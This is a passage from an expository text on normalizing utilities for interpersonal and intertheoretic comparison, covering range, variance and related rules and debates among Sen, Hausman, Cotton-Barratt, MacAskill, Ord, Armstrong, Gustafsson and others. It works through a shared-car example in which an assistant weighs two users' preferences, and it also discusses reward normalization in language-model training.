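Amartya Sen called the fairness argument for the 0-to-1 scale "dubious" in 1970 because other scales are just as symmetrical. His example sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all their options add up to 1. When everyone has the same number of options, this equalizes the distance from the worst option to the average. Andrew Sepielli raised a similar doubt in 2013 about a proposal for weighing rival moral theories, which also lack a common unit. He asked why one should equalize the maximum and the minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum.

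In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord treat both suggestions as serious rivals to range normalization. In the shared-car example, Ana's average is 40.5 and Ben's is 44.25. Dividing Ana's distance by Ben's gives the exchange rate.

| Distance the rule makes equal | Ana | Ben | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range normalization) | 100 | 100 | 1 | P |
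| Worst to average (Sen's example) | 40.5 | 44.25 | about 0.92 | P |
| Average to best (Sepielli's example) | 59.5 | 55.75 | about 1.07 | M |

All three rules apply the same formula to Ana and Ben. The online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists several such scalings and notes that all of them satisfy its symmetry axiom. So Sen is right that treating people symmetrically doesn't single out the 0-to-1 scale, and in this example the choice of scale decides who gets the car.

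Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that Sen's and Sepielli's scalings fail a different kind of symmetry. Suppose Ben's preferences were the exact reverse of Ana's, so that he rated D at 100, P at 0, M at 38 and Q at 100. Any change of plan that helped one of them would hurt the other equally, and it seems that neither should be favored. Range normalization gives every plan a total of 100 points, so all the plans tie. If the rule equalizes the distance from average to best, k is 59.5/40.5, or about 1.47, and Ben gets his way in every choice. If it equalizes the distance from worst to average, k is about 0.68 and Ana always gets hers. It is hard to defend a rule as even-handed if one person wins every decision merely because their utilities bunch near the top or the bottom of the scale.

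The invariance axiom gives a further answer to Sepielli, because redundant options shift the average. Suppose we put the pharmacy trip back on the list and equalize the distance from average to best. When Ben rates the trip at 40, k is about 1.19 and M wins. When he rates it at 90, his average rises, the distance to his best option shrinks, and k rises to about 1.45. Q then wins, so Ben gets the car for his appointment because he rates the pharmacy trip more highly. Under range normalization, the pharmacy trip doesn't affect k as long as it is neither his best option nor his worst. Anyone who treats Ben's feelings about lesser trips as evidence of how much the appointment means to him has to reject the invariance axiom, and with it the derivation of equal weights.

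Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give an argument that can lead to range normalization. A person who rates every option the same has no influence on which option gets the highest total. We could therefore measure people's say by how far their utilities are from completely flat, and rescale the utilities so that everyone's distance is the same. Suppose distance means the largest gap at any single option. If Ana's utilities run from 0 to 100, the nearest flat line is at 50 and her distance from it is 50, which is half her range, so giving everyone the same distance means giving everyone the same range. Ordinary straight-line distance leads instead to variance normalization, which the three philosophers prefer, partly because range normalization doesn't depend on how options are spread between the extremes.

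### Hausman's case for the zero-one rule

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that range normalization, which he calls the zero-one rule, is the only possible way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied. The arguments above rest on fairness or on axioms about how a planner should respond to preferences, but his uses no premise about fairness.

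He starts by taking literally the idea that utility only represents preference. A utility number then gives an outcome's place in someone's ranking and doesn't measure anything else that people have more or less of. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied. To say that Ana is worse off than Ben, one would have to bring in something besides preference, such as suffering. The same holds at the top. If utilities are bounded and measured by lotteries, fixing the bottom at 0 and the top at 1 gives each outcome in between a definite place on the scale.

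Hausman supports this with an argument about changing preferences. Suppose Ana, at the bottom of her ranking, is worse off than Ben at the bottom of his. Ana's preferences then gradually become identical to Ben's while she stays at the bottom. Her situation hasn't improved, since none of her preferences were satisfied before and none are now. Yet she now has the same preferences and position as Ben, so she must be as well off as he is, which means her situation has improved. Avoiding this contradiction requires accepting that they were equally well off from the start.

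Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that other normalizations are clearly available, in the sense that one can calculate them, as in the table above. That alone doesn't refute Hausman. If the distance from average to best is set equal for both people, Ben's full range is about 7% longer than Ana's, so moving him from his worst plan to his best counts for more than doing the same for her. Hausman could ask what there is more of, given that both go from complete frustration to complete satisfaction. Weintraub challenges him more directly in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* (1996), arguing that he fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only possible comparison.

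Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't make k equal to 1 for the shared car. His scale covers everything a person has ever conceived of, and today's options are a tiny part of that. If the difference between D and P covers a thousandth of Ana's ranking, and the difference between D and Q covers two thousandths of Ben's, then k is 2 and Ben gets the car. A person who can vividly imagine bliss would also count as worse off than someone in the same circumstances who can't imagine anything much better.

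Hausman accepts this odd consequence and uses it to argue against the view that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. He says that this view needs comparisons between people, that only the zero-one rule can provide them, and that the results are ethically implausible, so welfare must be something else. Weintraub replies that this last step, if sound, could also undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

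An assistant can use range normalization without settling that dispute. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible purposes of a normalization. The first is to describe how people's utilities really compare, which is how Hausman uses it. The second is to override the real comparison, for example to stop someone with extremely strong preferences from dominating every decision. The third is to give people an equitable way to agree when there is no fact about how their utilities compare. An equitable agreement may be enough for Ana and Ben, but they would first have to agree on which options set the ends of the scale. They would give up menu independence if they took the best and worst options from the current menu, or IIA if they took them from the whole setting.

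## Variance normalization

Range normalization uses only a person's highest and lowest utilities, whereas *variance normalization* sets the scale from all the options. It subtracts a person's average utility from each of their utilities and divides by the standard deviation:

normalized utility of x = (u(x) − average utility) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. It is the square root of the variance, which is the mean of the squared distances from the average. Subtracting the average from each utility and dividing by the standard deviation gives everyone's utilities an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Only the division affects the exchange rate between people's utilities. Statisticians call the rescaled numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have different units.

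If the four plans count equally, Ana's standard deviation is 42.7 points and Ben's is 38.1 (0.427 and 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1). Hers is larger because three of her four plans lie at the ends of her scale, while two of Ben's lie in between. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation therefore shrinks hers more, so k is 42.7/38.1, or about 1.12. This is enough to change the result. On the original scales, the compromise, M, wins with 125.8 points, while P gets 122.4 and Q gets 111.9.

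### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord developed the method mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Such a person might weight each theory's verdict by their credence in it (how likely they think it is to be true), but moral theories have no common unit either. For example, average utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize average well-being, and total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximize the sum. If we match their units in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision in a world of billions, even for someone who finds it much less credible. Matching them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead makes average utilitarianism determine almost every decision. The three philosophers want a scale on which equally credible theories have equal influence on decisions, an aim they call the principle of *equal say*.

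They also offer the method for combining people's preferences, where the principle of equal say is easier to defend because an assistant can be unfair to Ben. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a decision matters little according to some theory, the calculation should reflect that. Equal say still has a drawback when applied to people, because it ignores any real difference in how much the decisions matter to them, as range normalization does.

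Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that range normalization fails to meet its own standard of even-handedness when preferences have different shapes. *Bipolar* preferences put nearly all options at one of two levels, such as acceptable and unacceptable. *Outlier* preferences rate most options about the same, with a few that are extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose that, out of a hundred plans, Ana rates fifty at 0 and fifty at 100, while Ben rates one at 0, one at 100 and the other 98 close to 50. Their ranges are equal, so k is 1 under range normalization, and in almost any dispute Ana has 100 points at stake and Ben has hardly any. Ben's standard deviation is about 7 and Ana's is 50, so variance normalization raises k to about 7.

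Their main example is a woman named Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. If range normalization covers every option that could ever arise, the difference between lying and not lying takes up the whole absolutist scale, while saving a family of four takes up about two ten-billionths of the utilitarian scale. Sophie therefore has to tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

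Variance normalization can reverse this verdict, but only if extreme options are rare enough. Suppose half of all options involve lying, so the absolutist gap between lying and honesty is two standard deviations. At 1% credence, that gap counts for 0.02. Saving four lives at 99% credence outweighs it only if the utilitarian standard deviation is below about 200 lives. Because variance squares distances from the mean, even one option in a billion with ten billion lives at stake would raise the standard deviation above 300,000 lives, and Sophie would again have to tell the truth.

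Two related rules, also from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, avoid the squaring. *Mean absolute difference* (MD) normalization makes the average gap between two options the same for everyone. The other, which they abbreviate as MADAM, does this with the average distance from the median option. In Sophie's case, the one-in-a-billion extremes would add only 10 or 20 lives to these measures, so she could lie to the murderer as long as ordinary options differ by only a few lives. For the car, all three rules choose the compromise:

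| What the rule makes equal | Ana | Ben | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 100 | 100 | 1 | P |
| Average gap between two plans (MD) | 60.3 | 56.2 | about 1.07 | M |
| Standard deviation (variance normalization) | 42.7 | 38.1 | about 1.12 | M |
| Average distance from the median (MADAM) | 40.5 | 34.3 | about 1.18 | M |

The three philosophers doubt that intuitions about cases can settle which of the last three rules is best, so they rely on two formal arguments.

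### Distance from indifference

The first argument makes precise an idea mentioned under range normalization, that people's say can be measured by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. Ana's four utilities can be plotted as a point in four-dimensional space. Complete indifference means four equal utilities, and the points with equal coordinates form a line. The point on that line nearest to Ana's has all four coordinates at her average, 40.5. By Pythagoras's theorem, her distance from it is √(40.5² + 59.5² + 21.5² + 40.5²), or about 85.3. Ben's distance is about 76.3. Each distance is exactly twice the person's standard deviation. With n options, it is √n times the standard deviation for everybody, so equal distances mean equal variances.

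Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. If we add up the gaps at the four plans, the nearest point on the line lies at the median, and equal distances give MADAM. Taking only the largest gap gives range normalization. Of the infinitely many measures between these two, only straight-line distance treats every direction in the space alike. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that a preference for it may come down to mathematical taste. It is also hard to see why this property should matter to Ana and Ben. Each axis of the space represents one of the four plans, and a direction halfway between two axes doesn't correspond to anything the assistant could do. The argument does rule out scales that run from the average to the best or worst option, because they don't correspond to any such distance.

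### The value of a vote

The second argument uses *voting power*, the chance that one vote decides an election when all the ways the other people could vote are equally likely. Suppose the assistant has already added up the utilities of many other users, and we know nothing about which plans they favour. It now adds Ben's utilities with a very small weight. Ben prefers Q to M by 43 points, so adding his utilities reverses the order of those two plans only if the others put M ahead by less than 43 times his weight. Because his weight is small, the chance of such a close result is proportional to 43. For P and Q, which he rates 80 points apart, it is proportional to 80. Over all pairs of plans, his chance of changing the outcome is proportional to the average gap between his utilities. Giving everyone the same chance leads to MD normalization.

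But Ben also cares how much he gains when his vote is decisive. He gains 43 points if it replaces M with Q and 80 if it replaces P with Q. The chance of each change is proportional to the same gap, so multiplying chance by gain gives values proportional to 43² and 80². The average squared gap is proportional to the variance, so giving everyone's vote the same expected benefit requires variance normalization.

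This step appears to need a common unit, which nobody has, because it compares Ben's expected benefit with Ana's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond by requiring that the scale used to choose a plan also be used to measure benefits. Doubling Ben's scale then quadruples his expected benefit, because it doubles both his chance of being decisive and his measured gain. Only one scale gives his vote the same expected benefit as everyone else's. The argument identifies that scale, but it doesn't establish how Ben's gains really compare with Ana's, because it measures the benefits on the same scale it is choosing.

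The three philosophers find counting the gains more natural than counting only the chance of being decisive, and they prefer variance normalization partly because both arguments support it. Their second argument suits a large group of strangers better than it suits Ana and Ben, who are each half the electorate and whose preferences the assistant already knows. The proof also assumes that, before anyone knows the preferences, every option is equally likely to come out on top. That isn't true of D, since almost nobody wants the car to stay parked. Ben's 100-point preference for Q over D raises his standard deviation and so lowers his weight, although he will almost never need his vote to defeat D. Leaving D out of the calculation raises k from 1.12 to about 1.26. M still wins, but a choice between P and Q alone would go to Ben instead of Ana.

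### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with the same three philosophers and came to favour different rules. His essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* examines five scalings: range, average to best, worst to average, variance and mean difference. All five violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and under each, misreporting is sometimes advantageous. The scalings differ in how they handle options that don't matter.

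One of his tests is *cloning*. If two options are equally good for everyone, deleting one of them shouldn't change anyone's scale. Only range normalization passes, because a copy can't change the best or worst utility. Suppose the assistant's route planner lists Ben's appointment twice, once by the ring road and once through town, and neither user cares which road the car takes. There are now five plans, two of which are worth 0 to Ana and 100 to Ben. Her standard deviation falls to 41.5 and his rises to 40.8, so k drops to about 1.02, just below the threshold of 38/37. P now beats M by 120.3 to 120.0, so Ben loses the compromise because the planner listed his favorite option twice.

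Copies of Ana's errand have the opposite effect. One extra copy of P raises k to about 1.27, and five raise it to 1.46, at which point Ben gets the car for his appointment. An assistant that generates its own list of plans will often produce near-duplicates, so this is a practical problem. Whoever compiles the list can also influence the result by adding duplicates, without changing anyone's preferences.

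Armstrong's other test concerns details that nobody cares about. Suppose half of days are errand days, when only Ana cares who gets the car, and half are clinic days, when only Ben does. Serving the person who cares is worth 100 points to them, and not serving them is worth 0. The assistant now chooses among policies, which specify what it will do on each kind of day. Ben's expected utility is 50 under half the policies and 0 under the other half, so his standard deviation is 25. Ana's is the same, and k is 1.

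Suppose the policies can now distinguish sunny clinic days from cloudy ones, which are equally common. Some new policies serve Ben only on sunny days or only on cloudy days, and each is worth 25 to him. His range is still 50, but his standard deviation falls to about 17.7, and k rises to 1.41. Ben gains influence because the policies now distinguish the weather on the days he cares about. MD normalization has the same defect, but the three scalings that use only the best, worst or average utility don't. Armstrong finds this especially worrying because the world is full of details like this, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. To apply variance normalization properly, a designer would need to decide which details to ignore.

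Range normalization passes all of Armstrong's tests that any of the five scalings can pass, but he has doubts about what it means. It compares the best possible outcome with the worst, and he doesn't see why the worst should matter, especially since giving it weight might invite extortion. He finds the scale from the average to the best option most meaningful, because a good agent's job is to do better than a random choice. But that scale gives more influence to people whose utilities bunch near the top, as the example of reversed preferences in the section on range normalization showed. Armstrong says the joint work found no method that was clearly best in every way.

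A reader of his essay pointed out a practical advantage of variance. A system with a vast number of possible actions can't list them all, so it may never find the ones a given person ranks best and worst. It can still estimate a variance from a random sample, but the estimate depends on how it draws the sample.

### How much each option counts

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, accept that duplicate options are a problem for variance normalization as first stated. In their example, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical ones raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the two theories no longer have equal influence.

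Their solution is to weight the options with a *probability measure*, which assigns them non-negative weights that add up to 1. The average and the variance then use these weights. If each of the four plans for the car has a weight of 1/4, the two routes to Ben's clinic share Q's weight and get 1/8 each. The standard deviations stay at 42.7 and 38.1, k stays at 1.12, and M wins no matter how many routes the software lists.

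The measure also lets the rule handle preferences without a best or worst option, for which range normalization gives no answer. Suppose someone's options are worth 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. There is no best option, but the average and variance are both 2. This works only if the weights shrink fast enough compared with how fast the values grow. If the same options were worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, even the average would be infinite.

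Someone still has to choose the weights, and for the car they can decide the winner. Let Q have some weight and let the other three plans share the rest equally:

| Weight on Q | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below about 6% | Q |
| About 6% to 38% | M |
| Above about 38% | P |

The less weight Ben's favourite plan has, the narrower his spread becomes relative to Ana's, and the more his points count. Equal weights fall well within the range where M wins, but what counts as equal depends on the list of options. Equal weights on D, P, M and Q give Ben's appointment a quarter of the weight, while equal weights on the five-item list give it two fifths. The measure keeps the result stable once someone has fixed the weights, but it doesn't show which list is the right one to use.

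Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose using the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, roughly the probabilities a person would assign before learning anything about the world. They avoid current probabilities because these change as the decision-maker learns more, which would change the exchange rate. Different people have different priors, but the philosophers reply that anyone who combines preferences already has to assume a common set of probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem does assume one, but it only requires Ana and Ben to agree on things such as the chance that the clinic will cancel. Ana and Ben are unlikely to have any view on how probable each plan was before anybody knew anything.

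Gustafsson (2022) objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that what a person should do now shouldn't depend on probabilities they held in the past. He also cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is an ad hoc addition. His most specific criticism is that the measure deals with splitting an option but not with adding one. Describing two routes to the same clinic splits Q. If a second clinic opens that suits Ben equally well and is equally useless to Ana, that is a new option, and the two clinics together have more prior weight than the first had alone. With a weight of 1/5 for each of the five plans, k is again about 1.02 and Ana gets the car.

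Gustafsson's criticism applies if only the options now available set the scale. If the scale instead comes from a fixed measure over every option that could ever arise, the second clinic already had its weight before it opened, so its opening doesn't change the scale. Proponents disagree about which version is better.

### What equal say doesn't protect

Gustafsson's main argument concerns sequences of decisions. Suppose someone has equal credence in two moral theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise their credence in one of them to, say, 60%. Whichever theory gains, they will then choose between two options. The first option is slightly better according to the theory that gained, at 5 against 4, but much worse according to the other, at 1 against 4. With only two options, variance normalization makes these differences equally large, as range normalization does, so the person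 takes the first option, which the more credible theory favors. Before the person hears the argument, and assuming either theory is true, this plan has an expected value of 3.4 (60% of 5 plus 40% of 1), while always taking the second option has a value of 4. The rule therefore leads to a plan that is worse according to both theories.

An assistant could do the same to Ana and Ben. If it gives slightly more weight each day to whoever booked the car, and recalculates the scales from that day's two options, each user gains a little on their own days and loses much more on the other's. Over time, both are worse off. Even if each decision gives Ana and Ben equal say, both may prefer that each give way when the other has more to lose.

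Equal say also doesn't guarantee that everyone gains by taking part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers variance normalization as a way for separate agents to agree on a common goal, and rejects it because an agent may expect to lose by cooperating. In the shared-car example, nobody can do worse than the default, D, which is worth 0 to both users. But if Ana owned the car and could run her errand without asking anyone, the compromise would leave her 38 points worse off. Variance normalization would still select it, because the formula doesn't include what people could get on their own.

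### Variance normalization in machine learning

Machine learning engineers often divide by a standard deviation to put quantities on one scale, and some have used the method to combine competing goals. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied it to agents that learn by trial and error while weighing several moral theories. Such an agent makes many decisions in a row, and earlier work hadn't specified which variance to equalize in that case. The paper uses each theory's expected variance across the steps instead of rescaling at every step, so that some decisions can matter more than others under a given theory. It also describes a case in which the rule violates IIA in a particularly troubling way.

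Developers of language models now use nearly the same formula for rewards, the scores that training is meant to increase. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to one prompt. The method adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation. Adding first loses some information. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. If one reward measured Ana's satisfaction and another Ben's, this would be variance normalization with the sampled answers as the menu. The exchange rate between the two users could then change from one prompt to the next, depending on which answers the model happened to write.

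*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticizes this procedure because it still implicitly weights the rewards, as does every normalization of Ana's and Ben's utilities. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) raises a problem that appears only with three or more rewards. Even when all of them have the same variance, those that tend to rise and fall together reinforce one another in the sum, so they affect the total more than a reward that varies independently. If two scores measure the same quality of an answer, the sum counts that quality twice. But when each score stands for a different person, it seems right that two people who want the same thing should have more influence than one who wants something else.

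## Which options set the scale

Every normalization measures people's utilities over some set of options, and the choice of set can decide the outcome. In the kindergarten example, four children prefer x because it gives them a 1,001st toy, and the fifth needs y to survive. If only x and y set the scale, each child's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag add four unavailable options to the set. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys. The scale for those four children now runs from death at 0 to x at 1, with y just below x. If the extra toy is worth a thousandth of that distance, x still totals 4, but y totals about 4.996. y wins as long as the extra toy is worth less than a quarter of the distance.

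The example comes from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021), where it has no extra options. Pearce notes that with only two options nothing lies outside the menu, so IIA holds trivially. In his version a messenger tells him about the toys and the illness, and he revises his guess about what x and y would be like for each child. Pearce treats people's rankings as only hints about their experiences, and thinks a sympathetic observer should use every hint, including how people rank options they can't have. Peitler and Schlag replace this judgment with a formula, which works only if the set happens to contain the right options. If every added option had left the first four children alive with 1,000 or 1,001 toys, x would still have won.

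### Scaling on the menu or on the setting

Peitler and Schlag prove two theorems about what happens when a planner slightly relaxes one of Arrow's restrictions. In both, the planner has vNM preferences and satisfies Pareto and anonymity.

- If the planner keeps IIA and relaxes menu independence, the only possible rule is relative utilitarianism with each person's worst and best options taken from the menu.
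- If the planner keeps menu independence and relaxes IIA, the only possible rule is relative utilitarianism with the worst and best options taken from the whole setting.

The relaxed conditions still apply to *comparable* options. An option is comparable to a set if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery may differ from person to person. The compromise, M, is comparable to the other three plans for the car. Ana finds it exactly as good as a 62% chance of P and Ben as a 57% chance of Q, with D otherwise in both cases. No single lottery over D, P and Q works for both of them, so M isn't redundant in Dhillon and Mertens's sense. Under the relaxed menu independence condition, dropping a comparable option from the menu must still leave the ranking of the others unchanged. Under the relaxed IIA condition, people's opinions of a comparable option outside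 the menu must still have no effect, as long as it stays comparable.

The proof for two people starts with a menu of Q and its mirror image E, a plan worth 100 to Ana and 0 to Ben. If Ana and Ben swapped preferences, E and Q would trade places, and anonymity requires the planner's ranking to stay the same. Peitler and Schlag use duplicates of the two plans to show that the plans' labels can't matter either. E and Q must therefore tie, which makes k equal to 1. Adding D, P and M to the menu doesn't break the tie, because all three are comparable to E and Q. Removing E then leaves the ranking of the other plans unchanged.

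These results depend heavily on how comparability is defined. With finitely many options, an option is comparable exactly when it lies within everyone's existing range, so the relaxed conditions already assume that only the ends of a person's scale matter. Someone who prefers variance normalization would therefore reject those conditions. The theorems also require at least 2n + 4 options for n people, which is eight for Ana and Ben. With fewer than five options, other rules meet the same conditions.

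Small changes to the car example show a drawback of each rule. Suppose the car has to be back by noon, which rules out Q but not the compromise, M. Ben's best remaining plan is M at 57, so scaling on the menu raises k to 100/57, or about 1.75, and M beats P by 162 to 135. P had beaten M when Q was on the menu, so Ben gets the compromise because his favourite plan is impossible.

Suppose Q is available again and that on some other day Ana could have the car for a free weekend, which she would rate at 150. Scaling on the setting gives a k of 1.5. Q then gets 150 points, M 147.5 and P 130, so Ana loses the car today because she would enjoy a weekend that isn't one of today's options. This result can be defended, because if the weekend matters 1.5 times as much to her as the errand, the errand may be a fairly small thing in her life. But the numbers would be the same if the errand were important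 and the weekend wonderful.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. They recommend the setting for public policy, because governments often vote on one measure at a time and menu independence keeps those votes consistent. They advise using only these two sets, because a planner who may tailor the set to each case can justify almost any choice.

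### Students, adults and one price

In the pricing example, banning separate prices for students and adults raises total consumer surplus but hurts the students. The seller has no production costs, so the setting includes every pair of prices from zero upwards. This range puts natural limits on how well or badly each group can do. Each group does best when the product is free, which is worth $40,000 to the students and $245,000 to the adults, and worst when the price is so high that nobody buys.

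| | Surplus with separate prices | Surplus with one price | Normalized, separate prices | Normalized, one price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | $10,000 | $2,500 | 0.25 | about 0.06 |
| Adults | $61,250 | $80,000 | 0.25 | about 0.33 |

A ban lowers each student's position on the normalized scale by about 0.19 and raises each adult's by about 0.08. If the groups are equally large, scaling on the setting favours separate prices. It counts a dollar of the students' surplus as much as $6.13 of the adults', and the ban would be worthwhile only if that rate were below 2.5. The same scaling favours the ban if students make up less than about 29% of the population.

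Scaling each person's preferences using only the options on the menu gives a cruder answer. The menu has only two policies, so under the ban every student loses 1 and every adult gains 1. The ban therefore wins whenever adults outnumber students. If students are 40% of the population, this rule chooses the ban and the other rule does not.

The choice of setting makes little difference in this case. If the setting contained only prices from the students' $20 to the adults' $35, the threshold would move from 29% to about 27%. The high weight on students is harder to justify, since it comes entirely from the smaller dollar value they place on the product. Peitler and Schlag present it as making up for the compensation that adults don't pay. That seems right if students are short of money, but the weight would be the same if they were rich and didn't care much for the product.

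### Options nobody would choose

Neither Ana nor Ben prefers the default, D, to any other plan, yet it sets the bottom of Ben's scale. Without D, his worst plan is P, at 20, so his range shrinks to 80, k rises to 1.25, and the compromise wins. Who gets the car therefore depends on whether the list includes a plan nobody would pick. Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because of this kind of sensitivity.

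In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) avoid this by setting each person's scale using only the *Pareto frontier*, the options and lotteries where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the car example, the frontier runs from P through M to Q, so their rule chooses M whether or not D is available. They derive the rule from six axioms, including a version of IIA that lets the planner drop options as long as each person's best option and worst frontier option stay the same. If the axiom instead refers to each person's worst option overall, the result is relative utilitarianism.

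However, an option that nobody would choose can still be informative. Suppose Peitler and Schlag had added to the kindergarten example just one option, in which all five children die. Range normalization over the three options would choose the cure, but the frontier contains only x, y and lotteries between them, so x would win by 4 to 1 again. Scaling on the frontier also still depends on which options are available. If Q is impossible, only P, M and lotteries between them remain on the frontier, and P and M tie.

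### Going round in circles

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* calls scaling on each menu separately *narrow* normalization. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer *broad* normalization, which uses one scale for all decisions. Their version gives each person the same average range (or variance), weighting each menu the person might face by its probability. Scaling on the setting as a whole can give a different result. Suppose Ana's plans range from 0 to 100 points on half of all days and from 0 to 20 on the other half, while Ben's always range from 0 to 60. Their average ranges are equal, so k is 1, but over the whole setting Ana's range is 100 and Ben's is 60, so k is about 1.67.

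One of the three philosophers' reasons for preferring a broad scale is that every narrow method can go round in a circle. They imagine someone who divides her confidence among three moral theories, R, S and T, which value three options as follows:

| Option | R (40% credence) | S (30%) | T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method makes the gap between them equally large for all three theories, so the option with more total credence behind it wins. B beats A with 70% because R and T prefer it, C beats B with 70% because R and S prefer it, and A beats C with 60% because S and T prefer it. These results form a circle. A single scale covering all three options avoids the circle, because adding up the values in the table, weighted by credence, ranks C first with 1.1, then B with 1.0 and A with 0.9.

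The same cycle arises when three users with equal weights have the preferences of R, S and T, because two of them prefer the winner in each pairwise comparison. An assistant that considers one proposed change at a time would move from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each change takes everyone a little effort, all three users end up worse off than if the assistant had left A in place.

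When two users have equal weight, narrow scaling on pairs of options makes every dispute a tie, because it always sets k to the rate at which the two plans tie, such as 38/37 for P against M. This rules out a circle but gives the assistant no guidance. If the assistant weights one user more heavily, that user wins every dispute.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't think circles are necessarily decisive. They care more that a narrow scale can't treat some decisions as mattering more than others. Whether to lie may be minor for a utilitarian and very serious for a Kantian, but a narrow scale treats both as having the same amount at stake. Ana and Ben have the same problem if the assistant has to decide both who drives to hospital and which radio station is on.

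### A series of choices that is worse for everyone

Gustafsson's argument, introduced under variance normalization, shows how this insensitivity leads to a definite loss. In that version, the news about which theory is more credible also determined what was at stake. One might think this link is unrealistic, so Gustafsson gives a second case without it.

As before, new evidence is about to raise the probability of one of two equally credible theories to 60%. An independent fair coin toss now determines which of two choices comes up. In one choice, a risky option is worth 7 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, while a safe option is worth 6 according to both. In the other choice, the two theories' values for the risky option are swapped. Range and variance normalization again select the option that is best according to the more credible theory, and so does the Borda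 rule, which scores options by their rank. The selected option is therefore worth 7 or 6 according to the more credible theory, for an average of 6.5, and 1 or 6 according to the other, for an average of 3.5. If a given theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the evidence will favour it, so according to either theory the plan is worth 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 5.3, which is less than the 6 from always taking the safe option.

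The argument never compares one theory's units with the other's. It compares each theory's gains with that theory's own losses.

Ana and Ben can suffer the same kind of loss even if the assistant never favours whoever booked the car. Suppose that each day one plan would leave both at 4 points, while the other would raise one person to 5 and lower the other to 1, and that Ana and Ben take turns being the one who could gain. With equal weights and a scale set by the day's two options, the plans tie, so the assistant tosses a coin. Ana averages 4.5 on the days she could gain and 2.5 on the days Ben could, which makes 3.5 overall, and Ben averages the same. If each had always given up the chance to gain, both would have averaged 4.

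With three users, no coin is needed. Suppose each of three proposals gives a different user 5 points and takes 1 point from each of the other two. If the users vote on the proposals separately, each one loses two to one, even though accepting all three would leave everyone 3 points better off. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) describes a similar failure in referendums, where each of three voters wants a different issue accepted and the majority rejects all three.

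This result requires differences in how much people care. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) discusses a milder failure, Anscombe's paradox, in which deciding each issue by majority leaves most voters on the losing side of most issues. Majority voting can't put every voter in that position, because at least half of them win on each issue. For everyone to lose overall, people must care more about the issues they lose than about the ones they win, and a two-option scale removes the information about how much they care.

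A fixed exchange rate prevents such losses. If the assistant maximizes Ana's utility plus k times Ben's every day, with the same k, and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, it also maximizes the total over the whole series. No other series could then be better for both. As Gustafsson points out for theories, this holds even if the fixed rate is arbitrary. But a constant k of 100 would prevent these losses as well as a k of 1, so the argument supports keeping the rate fixed but doesn't help find the right one.

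Gustafsson also considers avoiding the problem by scaling on all the plans available at the start and then sticking to the result. He objects that this gives one moment a special status and makes today's right choice depend on options that are no longer available. With moral theories, sticking to the original plan would also mean ignoring new evidence about which theory is true. These objections seem weaker when the preferences belong to people. Keeping an agreement that Ana and Ben made at the start of the month doesn't mean ignoring evidence, and it is normal to think that Ben owes Ana something because she gave way on Monday, even though Monday's options are no longer available.

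The argument depends on the same people meeting repeatedly. If the assistant served a different pair of strangers each day, someone who gave way would never get the favour back. A policy of giving way could still be better for each of them before they knew which side of the dispute they would be on, but some would end up worse off under it.

Considering the decisions together can also matter for rules designed to be fair over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) shows that two such rules, Sequential Phragmén and MES, can select a series of decisions when another series would be better for some voters and worse for none. A third rule, PAV, never does this, but it requires all the decisions to be known in advance and is computationally hard.

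### What the assistant has to know

Scaling on the menu requires the least information, because the assistant only has to ask Ana and Ben about today's plans. It can do the same for a user who joined this morning.

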